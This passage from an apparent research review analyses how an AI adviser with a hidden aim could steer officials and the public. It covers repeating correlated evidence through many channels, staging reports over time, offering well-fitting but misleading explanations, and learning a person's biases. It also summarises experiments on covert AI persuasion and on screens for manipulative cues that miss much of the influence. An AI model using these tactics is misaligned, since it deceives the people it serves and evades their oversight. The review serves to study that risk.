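Levy and colleagues emphasise that the theorem describes a worst case. The decider misses all correlation between the signals, and the adviser can commit to a design and send as many signals as it likes. Even then, the adviser controls only her belief. She still takes the action that is best given that belief, so the adviser cannot get her to do something she would reject whatever she believed. Levy and colleagues cite experiments in which people neglect correlation, but this does not mean that anyone would accept 17 copies at face value.

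A decider accepts copies more easily when they come through different people, as they did for the politician in the LessWrong scenario. An earlier paper by Levy and colleagues models an owner who controls several news outlets. The owner can manipulate readers who correctly understand how informative each outlet is, and the owner's power grows with the number of outlets. An AI that drafts the staff memo, answers the outside expert's queries and writes the public comments is in much the same position.

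An AI can exploit correlation neglect by producing a lot of material through many channels, even if it knows no more about the files than the official does. As the number of copies grows, the prosecutor's test becomes less informative and he gets more convictions.

Some mistakes in combining sources do not have this effect. De Clippel and Zhang also consider someone who works out what each report implies on its own and then averages the answers. Seventeen copies of a test change her belief no more than one does. Her beliefs still average out to her prior, so the *p*/*t* ceiling still holds, and an adviser whose only goal is approval gains nothing from her mistake.

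### Spreading a message over time

An adviser can also gain by presenting evidence in stages. Kobayashi (2025), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, modeled a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge who gives base rates too little weight. The prosecutor does better by presenting his evidence in two steps than all at once, because the judge treats her belief after the first step as the base rate for the second and gives that too little weight as well.

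By our calculation, the first report need not contain any information. The judge who gives the base rate half its proper weight moves from 30% to about 40% after a report that fits guilt and innocence equally well, because the report prompts her to update. The second report can then be weaker evidence. The prosecutor can incriminate 81% of innocent defendants and get 87 convictions per 100 defendants, compared with 76 if he presents everything at once. If he could give four empty reports before the real one, he would get 98.

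A judge might notice that a report was empty, but the prosecutor could disguise it by filling it with facts that are equally common among the guilty and the innocent. He needs regular access to her and a good idea of how she errs, and an AI that sends an official a daily briefing has the access. Sequence also matters with this error, unlike with correlation neglect. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) points out that a person who neglects correlation ends up with the same belief whatever order the signals come in, even if they all come at once.

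### Explaining facts she already knows

So far, the adviser has controlled which evidence the decider sees. Without that control, it can still steer her by telling her what the known facts mean. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) analyses a persuader who offers a "model", an account of how likely the facts would have been in each possible state of the world. The listener finds a model more compelling when it makes the facts more likely, given what she believed beforehand.

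This limits the persuader, because accounts that fit the facts better move beliefs less. For a yes-or-no question, the limit follows from Bayes' rule. If an account gives the facts a probability *a* under guilt and *b* under innocence, its fit is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and a listener who adopts it ends up with a posterior of *pa* divided by the fit. Since *a* is at most 1, she can reach her threshold *t* only if

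fit ≤ *p*/*t*.

The old ceiling on approvals has become a ceiling on how well a successful story can fit.

For the judge, that ceiling is 0.6. Suppose everyone agrees that the defendant left town the day after the crime. In truth, one person in ten would have left that day, guilty or not, so the departure is no evidence either way. The prosecutor claims that a guilty man would certainly have left, and that only three in seven innocent people would have left for other reasons. His account has a fit of 0.6 and brings the judge's estimated probability of guilt to 50%. The true account has a fit of 0.1. Even if the judge has heard it, she may prefer the prosecutor's account because it explains the departure better.

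Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that people who know the true model can be most misled when that model fits the evidence poorly. This is a particular danger with large files full of chance details. If a file contains ten facts about the defendant, each true of half of all people regardless of guilt, the true account gives this exact combination a probability of about 1 in 1,000. A story that gave it a probability of 10% under guilt and about 4% under innocence would raise the judge's probability of guilt to 50% and fit roughly 60 times better than the true account. Giving her access to every document is a common remedy for selective evidence, but it does not help here and may make things worse.

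A rival persuader can help somewhat. The defence might reply that anyone would have left town after such a shocking crime. This account has a perfect fit of 1 and leaves the judge at her initial 30%. Because the best-fitting accounts move beliefs least, competition between persuaders tends to keep the facts from changing the judge's beliefs. That would protect her when the facts are uninformative, as here, but she would also lose useful information, because the defence could explain away a genuine fingerprint the same way. An official who had two AIs argue opposite sides might avoid being misled but learn very little.

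A persuader with many listeners does better if it can give each a different account in private. An account only has to move each listener as far as her own threshold, and listeners start from different priors, so an account that works for one may fail with another. An AI can tailor its account by talking to each official separately, whereas a politician addressing a crowd has to give everyone the same one.

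A self-interested explanation does not always leave people worse off. In their online appendix, Schwartzstein and Sunderam split its effect into what the listener would gain by replacing her usual way of reading the facts with the true one, and what she loses because the persuader's account differs from the truth. If she would have misread the facts badly on her own, a slanted explanation may still be an improvement.

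An adviser can also exploit flaws in the decider's own understanding. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) considers a persuader who wants someone to believe that one thing has no effect on another when it does. A sophisticated listener resists because the persuader can never prove this claim conclusively, but a naive one may be convinced through what the paper calls "persuasion by nitpicking". Suppose an official rightly believes that inspections prevent accidents but is wrong about some other link in the chain, such as what makes firms hire safety staff. An AI could expose that error and offer a new explanation that fits all the data but in which inspections do nothing. If the official accepts the whole explanation because it corrects one real mistake, she gives up her true belief that inspections prevent accidents.

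An adviser that persuades by offering explanations is more effective if it can search a large body of facts for the story that fits best and knows what its listener already believes. Knowing more about the truth helps it little, except in judging how strong competing explanations are.

### Learning how a particular person errs

Most of these results assume that the adviser knows exactly how the decider reasons. An adviser that isn't sure has to present stronger evidence than it would otherwise need. De Clippel and Zhang consider a prosecutor who fears that the judge's belief may be slightly off in either direction. If it could be off by ten percentage points, he needs evidence that would make a judge who reasons correctly 60% sure of guilt, and he gets 50 convictions in 100 cases instead of 60. The judge then decides 80 of the 100 cases correctly, ten more than if the prosecutor had been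 sure how she reasoned.

An adviser that advises the same person repeatedly can shrink this margin by watching what she does. Pan and colleagues describe an online marketplace that warns merchants about possible fraud. Some merchants treat a warning as strong evidence, and others mostly discount it. The marketplace observes only whether they ship the order, not what they believe.

In the paper's method, the adviser starts with evidence strong enough for the most sceptical person it could persuade and weakens it in small steps. When the decider refuses, the adviser returns to the last level that worked and continues in much smaller steps. This works because evidence stronger than necessary still persuades her and loses only a few approvals, whereas evidence that is too weak gets none. Compared with an adviser that knew her bias from the start, its total loss grows only with log log *T*, where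 *T* is the number of decisions, and no method can do fundamentally better. Going from a thousand decisions to a million raises log log *T* by little more than a third.

The decider can gain or lose when the adviser learns how she reasons. In an example from Pan and colleagues, an adviser who wrongly assumes she reasons perfectly offers evidence too weak to persuade her, and she misses a gain she would otherwise have had. If her bias is slightly different, she benefits from the adviser's ignorance.

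An AI adviser might also be able to test its evidence on simulated people before showing any to the official, if the simulation is good enough. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a language model to play a receiver with correlation neglect and gives the formula for her mistaken belief.

The adviser hardly needs such knowledge when the decider neglects correlation. Seventeen copies of the prosecutor's test only just persuade the judge, and she would acquit if she realised that two of them were the same. If he sends 40 instead, she would have to recognise 24 as repeats before she changed her verdict. The extra copies do not reduce his convictions, whereas a prosecutor facing a judge who reasons almost perfectly has to give up some convictions to be safe.

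### Are people more vigilant than this?

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people are much harder to fool than such models suggest. If listeners were easy to mislead, they would do better to stop listening, and speakers would then have no reason to talk. They conclude that human communication could have lasted only because people are good at filtering what others tell them, an ability they call epistemic vigilance. People consider whether a speaker is competent and has an interest in being believed. They also compare a claim with what they already know, and they judge other people's arguments more critically than their own.

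A vigilant judge resembles the one in the first table who changed her belief only half as much as she should have. That judge did better than a perfect reasoner, so suspicion of an adviser with an obvious interest can protect the decider. This also fits the result for cheap talk, where a prosecutor who only asserted guilt persuaded nobody.

But suspicion of each report is a weak defence against many reports. Suppose the judge's suspicion leads her to give each of the prosecutor's tests only half its proper weight in the odds. The prosecutor then needs 34 copies instead of 17, but he still gets 96.5 convictions. To stop him, she has to suspect that the tests share an origin, which is a separate question from whether each one is reliable. When the reports come from colleagues who believe what they are saying, checking the speakers for self-interest will not reveal that an AI is behind them.

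If the decider checks an explanation against what she already knows, she faces a similar difficulty, because the persuader has chosen the explanation to fit those facts. Vigilance should work best against a single, identifiable adviser making a surprising claim that serves its own interests. An AI that is better at predicting people can avoid looking like that, but experiments are needed to show how far real AI persuaders get past people's defences.

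## How persuasive are current AI systems, and what makes them more so?

When researchers compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in text conversations, the AI changed people's minds more than any group of humans did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. The researchers preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting any data.

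Three of the experiments measured opinions. Each listener rated her agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a partner for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The partner was either a person or a leading AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and the researchers did not tell her which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders raised agreement by about 13 points compared with that group.

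| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The tournament winners had advanced through four rounds against more than a thousand other people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each of the 275 people in the first two experiments was, and none was as persuasive as the average AI. Among listeners who initially opposed a proposal,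 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

### The effect of speed and length

Training the humans did not close the gap. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but they gained only one point of persuasion, which could be chance. Measured against the AI models in the same experiment, the debaters had been 6.0 points behind before coaching and were 4.1 behind after it. (The 4.6 in the table compares them with the AI average across three experiments.)

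A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed cut its lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to zero. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

In a comparison of 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in how persuasive the groups were. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well. Listeners' sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

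The experiment shows that volume matters, but it doesn't prove that facts are what persuade people, because the slowed-down AI differed from the original in several ways at once. Listeners also felt less understood by it and enjoyed the conversation less, though their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by nearly twice as much. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each extra claim may persuade a little, that a longer list is more likely to include the argument a listener cares about, or that people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

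The third explanation would make people easy to exploit. If an AI can produce 37 claims for either side of a question, then producing 37 for one side is little evidence that that side is right. A Bayesian decider who knew this would consider what the claims established and ignore how many there were.

### From opinions to money

The fourth experiment measured what people did. Each listener received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21p and the canvassers increased it by about 7p.

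From these figures, we calculate a rough steering ratio of at least 0.21. If the AI could have spent the bonuses itself, it would have given away the full pound each time, a gain of at most 100p per person. Few people have strong feelings about what happens to a £1 bonus, so the ratio could be much lower for a decision that matters more to them.

Persuading someone to act may take different methods from changing their opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of petitions and donations, found sizable effects on behaviour, but the approaches that gave the most information were less effective at producing action. In the donation experiment, the researchers therefore told the AI to concentrate on what a donation would achieve. An AI adviser may be able to get an official to sign a proposal without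 greatly changing what the official believes about it.

### Which capabilities raised persuasion?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared possible sources of an AI's persuasiveness. In the study, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, and the conversations covered 707 issues. The largest amount of computing power used to train a model was more than 10,000 times the smallest. The researchers also varied the models' instructions, what the models were told about the listener, and their post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text.

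| What changed | Points of persuasion added |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Choosing the draft reply predicted to persuade most (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on examples of persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
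| Information about the individual listener | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and were released less than eight months apart. The change in post-training between them increased persuasiveness by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The researchers trained a second model to predict how far each draft reply would shift the listener's view. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 drafts and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, matching the older and much larger GPT-4o. Restricting a developer's largest models therefore does not prevent other people from building a persuasive one.

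Telling the model to use facts worked better than any technique borrowed from psychology and campaigning. Two of those techniques, appealing to listeners' moral values and "deep canvassing" (drawing out their own experiences), did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Talking to the AI was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, so an adviser that can answer an official's questions has an advantage over a written report.

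Personalisation, which many people fear most, added little to the models' persuasiveness. The models received the listener's starting opinion and her reasons for it, and in some versions also nine facts such as her age, gender and party. No method of personalising added more than one point. But the experiment did not test anything comparable to a system that has read an official's drafts and messages for a year, which would have far more information about her.

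### What happened to accuracy

Methods that made the models more persuasive often made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to argue using facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

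The errors seem to come from making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A misaligned adviser therefore has little to gain from inventing facts if it can find enough true ones that favour its side.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. Both versions changed beliefs substantially, and people reported more trust in AI after it promoted the theory than after it debunked it. Telling the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, where the facts were heavily against its side. This instruction would probably do less to restrain an adviser on an ordinary approval decision, because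 most proposals have some true facts on each side. In Arieli and Stewart's model, the company reached the *p*/*t* ceiling using only genuine test results.

These experiments also suggest that people do not discount one-sided advice as a Bayesian would. The 707 issues were politically balanced, and the models moved people towards whichever position the researchers had assigned. If agreement behaves like a probability, a Bayesian with a correct prior who knew how the researchers had chosen the position would not have moved towards it on average, because her posteriors would average to her prior. The participants did move, so they either did not know how the AI came to its position or did not allow for it.

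### Do newer models persuade better?

Comparisons with political advertising suggest that newer models are more persuasive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, was about as persuasive on immigration as human campaign material. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four newer models on the same subject. Talking to one of them won over about 20 people in 100, while a campaign video of a minute or less won over about 14. A conversation takes longer than a video, so this does not show that the AI argued better than the person in the video.

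Chen and colleagues tested the next generation of models in November 2025. They included Grok 4 in both rounds, so it can serve as a rough baseline. By our calculation from their results on the minimum wage, Claude's persuasive effect was 25% larger than Grok 4's in the first round, and a newer Claude's was 56% larger in the second. GPT went from 8% below Grok 4 to 36% above it, and Gemini from 11% above to 27% above. The comparison is only approximate because the second round used different participants and had the AI argue against whatever view each of them held. The change for each developer could also be due to chance, although all three rose relative to Grok 4.

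Chen and colleagues also found mixed evidence on whether facts persuade. They used the same instruction to argue with information as the 2025 experiments, and it made no overall difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over 20 people in 100 with the instruction and 17 without it, but GPT-5 won over only 11 with it and 20 without. When the researchers rated the conversations, they found no relation between citing sources and figures and how far people moved. Urging people to do something, such as call their representative, had the strongest link with how far they moved. But the persuasion may have led to the urging, because a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a phone call to someone it is already persuading.

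One possible reason for the disagreement is how much the AI wrote. The chatbots in Chen and colleagues' second round wrote about 760 words in a typical conversation. In the experiments against debaters, the AI wrote roughly 1,800 words, which we estimated from its average message length and the typical number of turns. An instruction to include more facts might matter less when the conversation is short.

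The ability to produce more material is the capability with the best evidence so far of making an AI adviser more persuasive. Predicting which replies work on listeners in general has also helped, but tailoring arguments to one person has hardly helped. Larger models contain more knowledge and are somewhat more persuasive, but inaccurate claims persuaded listeners about as much as accurate ones, so an AI can become more persuasive without becoming a better source of information. An official who judges her adviser by how much relevant material it produces would be rewarding what makes it persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues finished their experiments with debaters and canvassers in May 2026, so they tested no model released since then.

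### Why has AI not swung elections?

If AI persuades this well, its effects should be visible outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for them in the US midterm elections of November 2026 and found almost none. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans accounting for about 90% of the spending. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and advertisements differ from conversations with an AI.

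Campaigns also tried conversations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that work from material the campaign has approved and can hold thousands of text conversations a day. According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters targeted. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at a firm that sells such a service gave a higher reply rate of 5% to 10%, and said that 10% to 20% of those who reply go on to exchange ten or more texts.

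Covert foreign campaigns have done no better. In OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Some were getting no replies from other people, so they used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the hard part is getting someone's attention. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, once the cost of reaching people is included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is modest because a campaign still has to pay to reach each voter, however little the AI conversation costs.

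The research organisation Forethought reached a similar view in Linch (2026), *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*. Linch's best guess is that current systems are more persuasive than the median person but less persuasive than the median professional, if persuasion includes everything from writing books to building relationships. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, which test a narrow task under contrived conditions.

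### An adviser already has the official's attention

Low engagement is enough to explain why the campaigns achieved so little. If only 1.7% of targeted voters answered a chatbot, and each of them moved by the full 13 points found in the experiments, the average shift among all targeted voters would be about 0.2 points by our calculation. That is too small to detect in any election result or poll. We can therefore learn very little from the midterms about how persuasive the AI was to people who engaged with it.

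Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, read long and detailed messages, treat the AI as a trusted source, and probably have no strong views on the subject. This objection is a good reason to doubt that chatbots will swing elections, but most of it does not apply to advice-only deployment, because an official who opens a new file and asks her AI adviser what to do is in the same position as the participants.

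One episode outside the laboratory supports this. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, so they too have asked to hear the other side. In a test by OpenAI, contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments better than about 78% of the human ones. Researchers in Zurich then secretly had GPT-4o post on the forum. Linch reports that its rate of changing minds put it in the 98th percentile of users. The accounts also used false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor, which may have made them more persuasive. An office's AI adviser could not lie about itself in the same way.

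Knowing that the adviser is an AI may not make the official more cautious either. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The replies always came from an AI, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI had no real opinion, or a fixed one, so they saw little point in trying to change it. Arguing back helps people find the weak points in a case, and Mercier and Sperber count it among people's main defences.

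The best evidence against a large effect comes from people who were already using a chatbot. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary one and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Support for the policy shifted by about one percentage point after eight weeks of quiet argument, compared with 21 points after the single open conversation.

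Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an openly persuasive conversation. In this experiment the AI did not have to compete for people's time, but people had to raise the subject themselves. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails may seldom bring up economic policy, and may not want an opinion when they do.

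An official's AI adviser would hide its aim, like the quiet chatbot, but it would also discuss the very question she has to decide, at length and at her request, as in the open conversation. Kalla's result is therefore reassuring about an AI that tries to shift an official's general outlook through passing remarks, but much less so about one that recommends a decision to her. Kalla's experiment did not include a condition in which the AI hid its aim while people asked it about the decision itself, so it can't separate the effect of hiding the aim from the effect of discussing the question directly.

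### How long the effect lasts

Much of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found that 57% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's effect remained after five weeks. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Among people in the donation experiment who received another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI gave no more than those who had not.

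This fading protects a voter who hears an argument in spring and votes in autumn, but it does little for an official who reads a recommendation and signs it the same afternoon. If she waited a month without going back to the AI, roughly half the effect might wear off. An adviser she consults every day could renew the effect each time, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase it.

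They also tested persuasion only between strangers. The listeners had no history with the AI, whereas an official may have received months of good advice from it. In Sobel's theory, such a history makes a later misleading recommendation believable. Trust could also protect the official if she trusts a colleague who disagrees with the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that someone the listener already knows might be more persuasive than the strangers the AI outperformed.

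The listeners had nothing to lose by agreeing, and nobody would hold them responsible for a mistake. A professional knows more about her subject and may have to defend her decision. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among listeners who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). But all the listeners were giving opinions on policies with no agreed right answer, and such opinions are easier to change than a judgement that can later be checked against the facts. Experiments with money or welfare at stake come closer to an official's position, because they can show whether an AI can persuade people to make choices that harm them.

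## Do people follow AI advice that works against them?

People often follow AI advice that leaves them worse off, though how often depends heavily on the decision. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to imagine three everyday situations and choose among four options in each. About half the participants made shopping decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. The others decided how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend.

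Each situation had one best option and three that the researchers had designed to be harmful. For example, a shopper could pick a suitable product, one that looked like a scam, one that was over budget, or a cheap one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the budget. Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

GPT-4o came in three versions, the first of which was neutral and tried to help. The second had a hidden aim. It would score 100 points for steering the person to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the best option. The third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery and false urgency.

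| Version of the AI | Shopping: moved to a harmful option | Shopping: moved to the best option | Emotional: moved to a harmful option | Emotional: moved to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(These figures come from the paper's results. Its abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two shopping figures. People who switched from one harmful option to another count as having moved to a harmful one.)

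The shoppers had already read about the missing reviews and the recurring fees, so the AI mostly changed how they judged facts they already knew. Schwartzstein and Sunderam modelled this kind of influence. Of the replies from the version with tactics, 23% diverted attention from a drawback, 16% presented a drawback as an advantage, and only 4% made up information.

The experiment probably overstates how easily people are steered when they have something to lose, because the situations were imaginary and nobody faced the consequences of a bad choice. Even with the neutral version, 28% of shoppers came to prefer a harmful option they had not preferred before, so hidden aims do not explain all of the change in preferences.

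### Do manipulative tactics make the difference?

Adding a list of tactics did not lead more people to choose a harmful option. A much larger Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), also found that an AI can steer people without relying on obvious manipulation. The study included nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safer fund and a riskier one, or chose between two health supplements. They then discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side.

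The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. They gave another version the same goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. A control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the study compared conversation with slanted reading material rather than with no advice.

Afterwards, participants could act on their view, sometimes by giving up part of a small bonus. We calculated these percentages from the study's counts. The "switched" rows include only people who started on the opposite side from the AI or the cards.

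| Outcome | Slanted cards | AI with a covert goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked to see a financial adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
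| Health: asked to see a health adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI changed beliefs more than it changed behaviour. In the policy experiments, it got many more people to switch sides than the cards did, but the small rise in donations could be due to chance. In finance, more people invested their bonus after talking to the AI, but the money went into whatever mix of funds they had chosen, so this shows they were more confident in their choice, whether or not it was the one the AI promoted. Neither fund and neither supplement was plainly the wrong choice, so the study measures steering more than harm.

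Health was the exception. The model given only a covert goal did no better than the cards, and the version told to manipulate beat them only at getting people to switch supplements. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health topics may have made the model stick closely to its script. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than in other domains. The cards were also unusually persuasive on health, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from other users.

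The researchers used another language model to look for manipulative cues in the policy conversations. It detected at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% from the other. Yet the two versions were about equally effective on policy. Beliefs were less likely to change in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to change in those that maligned some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. No cue was significantly linked to what people did.

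Several things could explain why more cues did not mean more success. Both versions argued for one side, which may explain most of their influence. People may also resist pressure once they notice it. Or the AI may have used guilt mainly when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is. The cues are also hard to identify. On a set of difficult cases, the model used to detect them agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. An office that screened its AI adviser's messages for threats and guilt-trips could therefore miss much of the adviser's influence.

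### What if people are paid to get the answer right?

Participants in these studies had little to gain by resisting the AI. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Each answered ten two-choice questions on trivia, common misconceptions or future events. Some worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

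| Quiz taker's partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

In the original study, people working alone got 70.2% of answers right. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, people working alone got 75.3% right, compared with 83.6% when the AI argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one.

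The persuader was as likely to argue for the wrong answer as for the right one, so the side it took was no evidence of which answer was right, as with an adviser at *q* = 0.5 in Dworczak and Smolin's model. The quiz takers did not know this, only that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful". We calculate that Claude left them, on average, about 1.5 points less accurate than people working alone.

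People chose Claude's answer 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong, so their own knowledge still protected them on many questions. Claude's messages were longer than those of the human persuaders and used more words of complete certainty, such as "totally". People were more likely to agree with persuaders who used such words, but this accounted for only a small part of Claude's lead.

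An AI can mislead people without trying to persuade them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult ChatGPT whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting one, at random, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, although they consulted it on only about half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its advice about 80% of the time.

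Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They accept that deferring to a system that is usually better can be sensible, and someone who has seen ChatGPT solve many puzzles has a reason to believe its next answer. But participants with access to the AI were more confident than those without it (77% compared with 65%), even though about half its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall reliably when they received more wrong answers, which suggests that many did not notice. Having the final decision did not protect them from errors they could have found by working through the puzzles themselves.

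### What made people resist

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of the 450 participants received 20 cents for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. This raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Because the experiment combined payment and feedback, it does not show which one mattered. The distinction is important for officials, who may have a strong incentive to be right but wait years to learn whether they were.

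When people worked without the AI, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle reduced their accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But among those who consulted the AI, the limit did not make people reliably more likely to follow a wrong answer (72% with the limit, 75% without).

The quiz takers grew more sceptical of Claude with experience. With each further question, the share who followed it to a wrong answer fell by about 1.6 percentage points. The share who agreed when it argued for the right answer did not reliably fall. Liu and colleagues also looked at people who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it. After such an experience, they agreed with Claude 60.5% of the time across all questions, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference.

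Claude argued for the right answer on about half the questions, so someone who ignored it completely would still have agreed with it about half the time. Measured against that baseline, catching it once removed roughly half of its influence. But these people had many chances to catch Claude. If an adviser built up trust first, as in Sobel's theory, they would have no chance to catch it until an important decision came up.

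Some people were harder to mislead than others. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were more likely to reject wrong advice, and people who trusted AI more were less likely to reject it. In Sabour and colleagues' study, shoppers with lower self-esteem were more likely to move to a harmful option.

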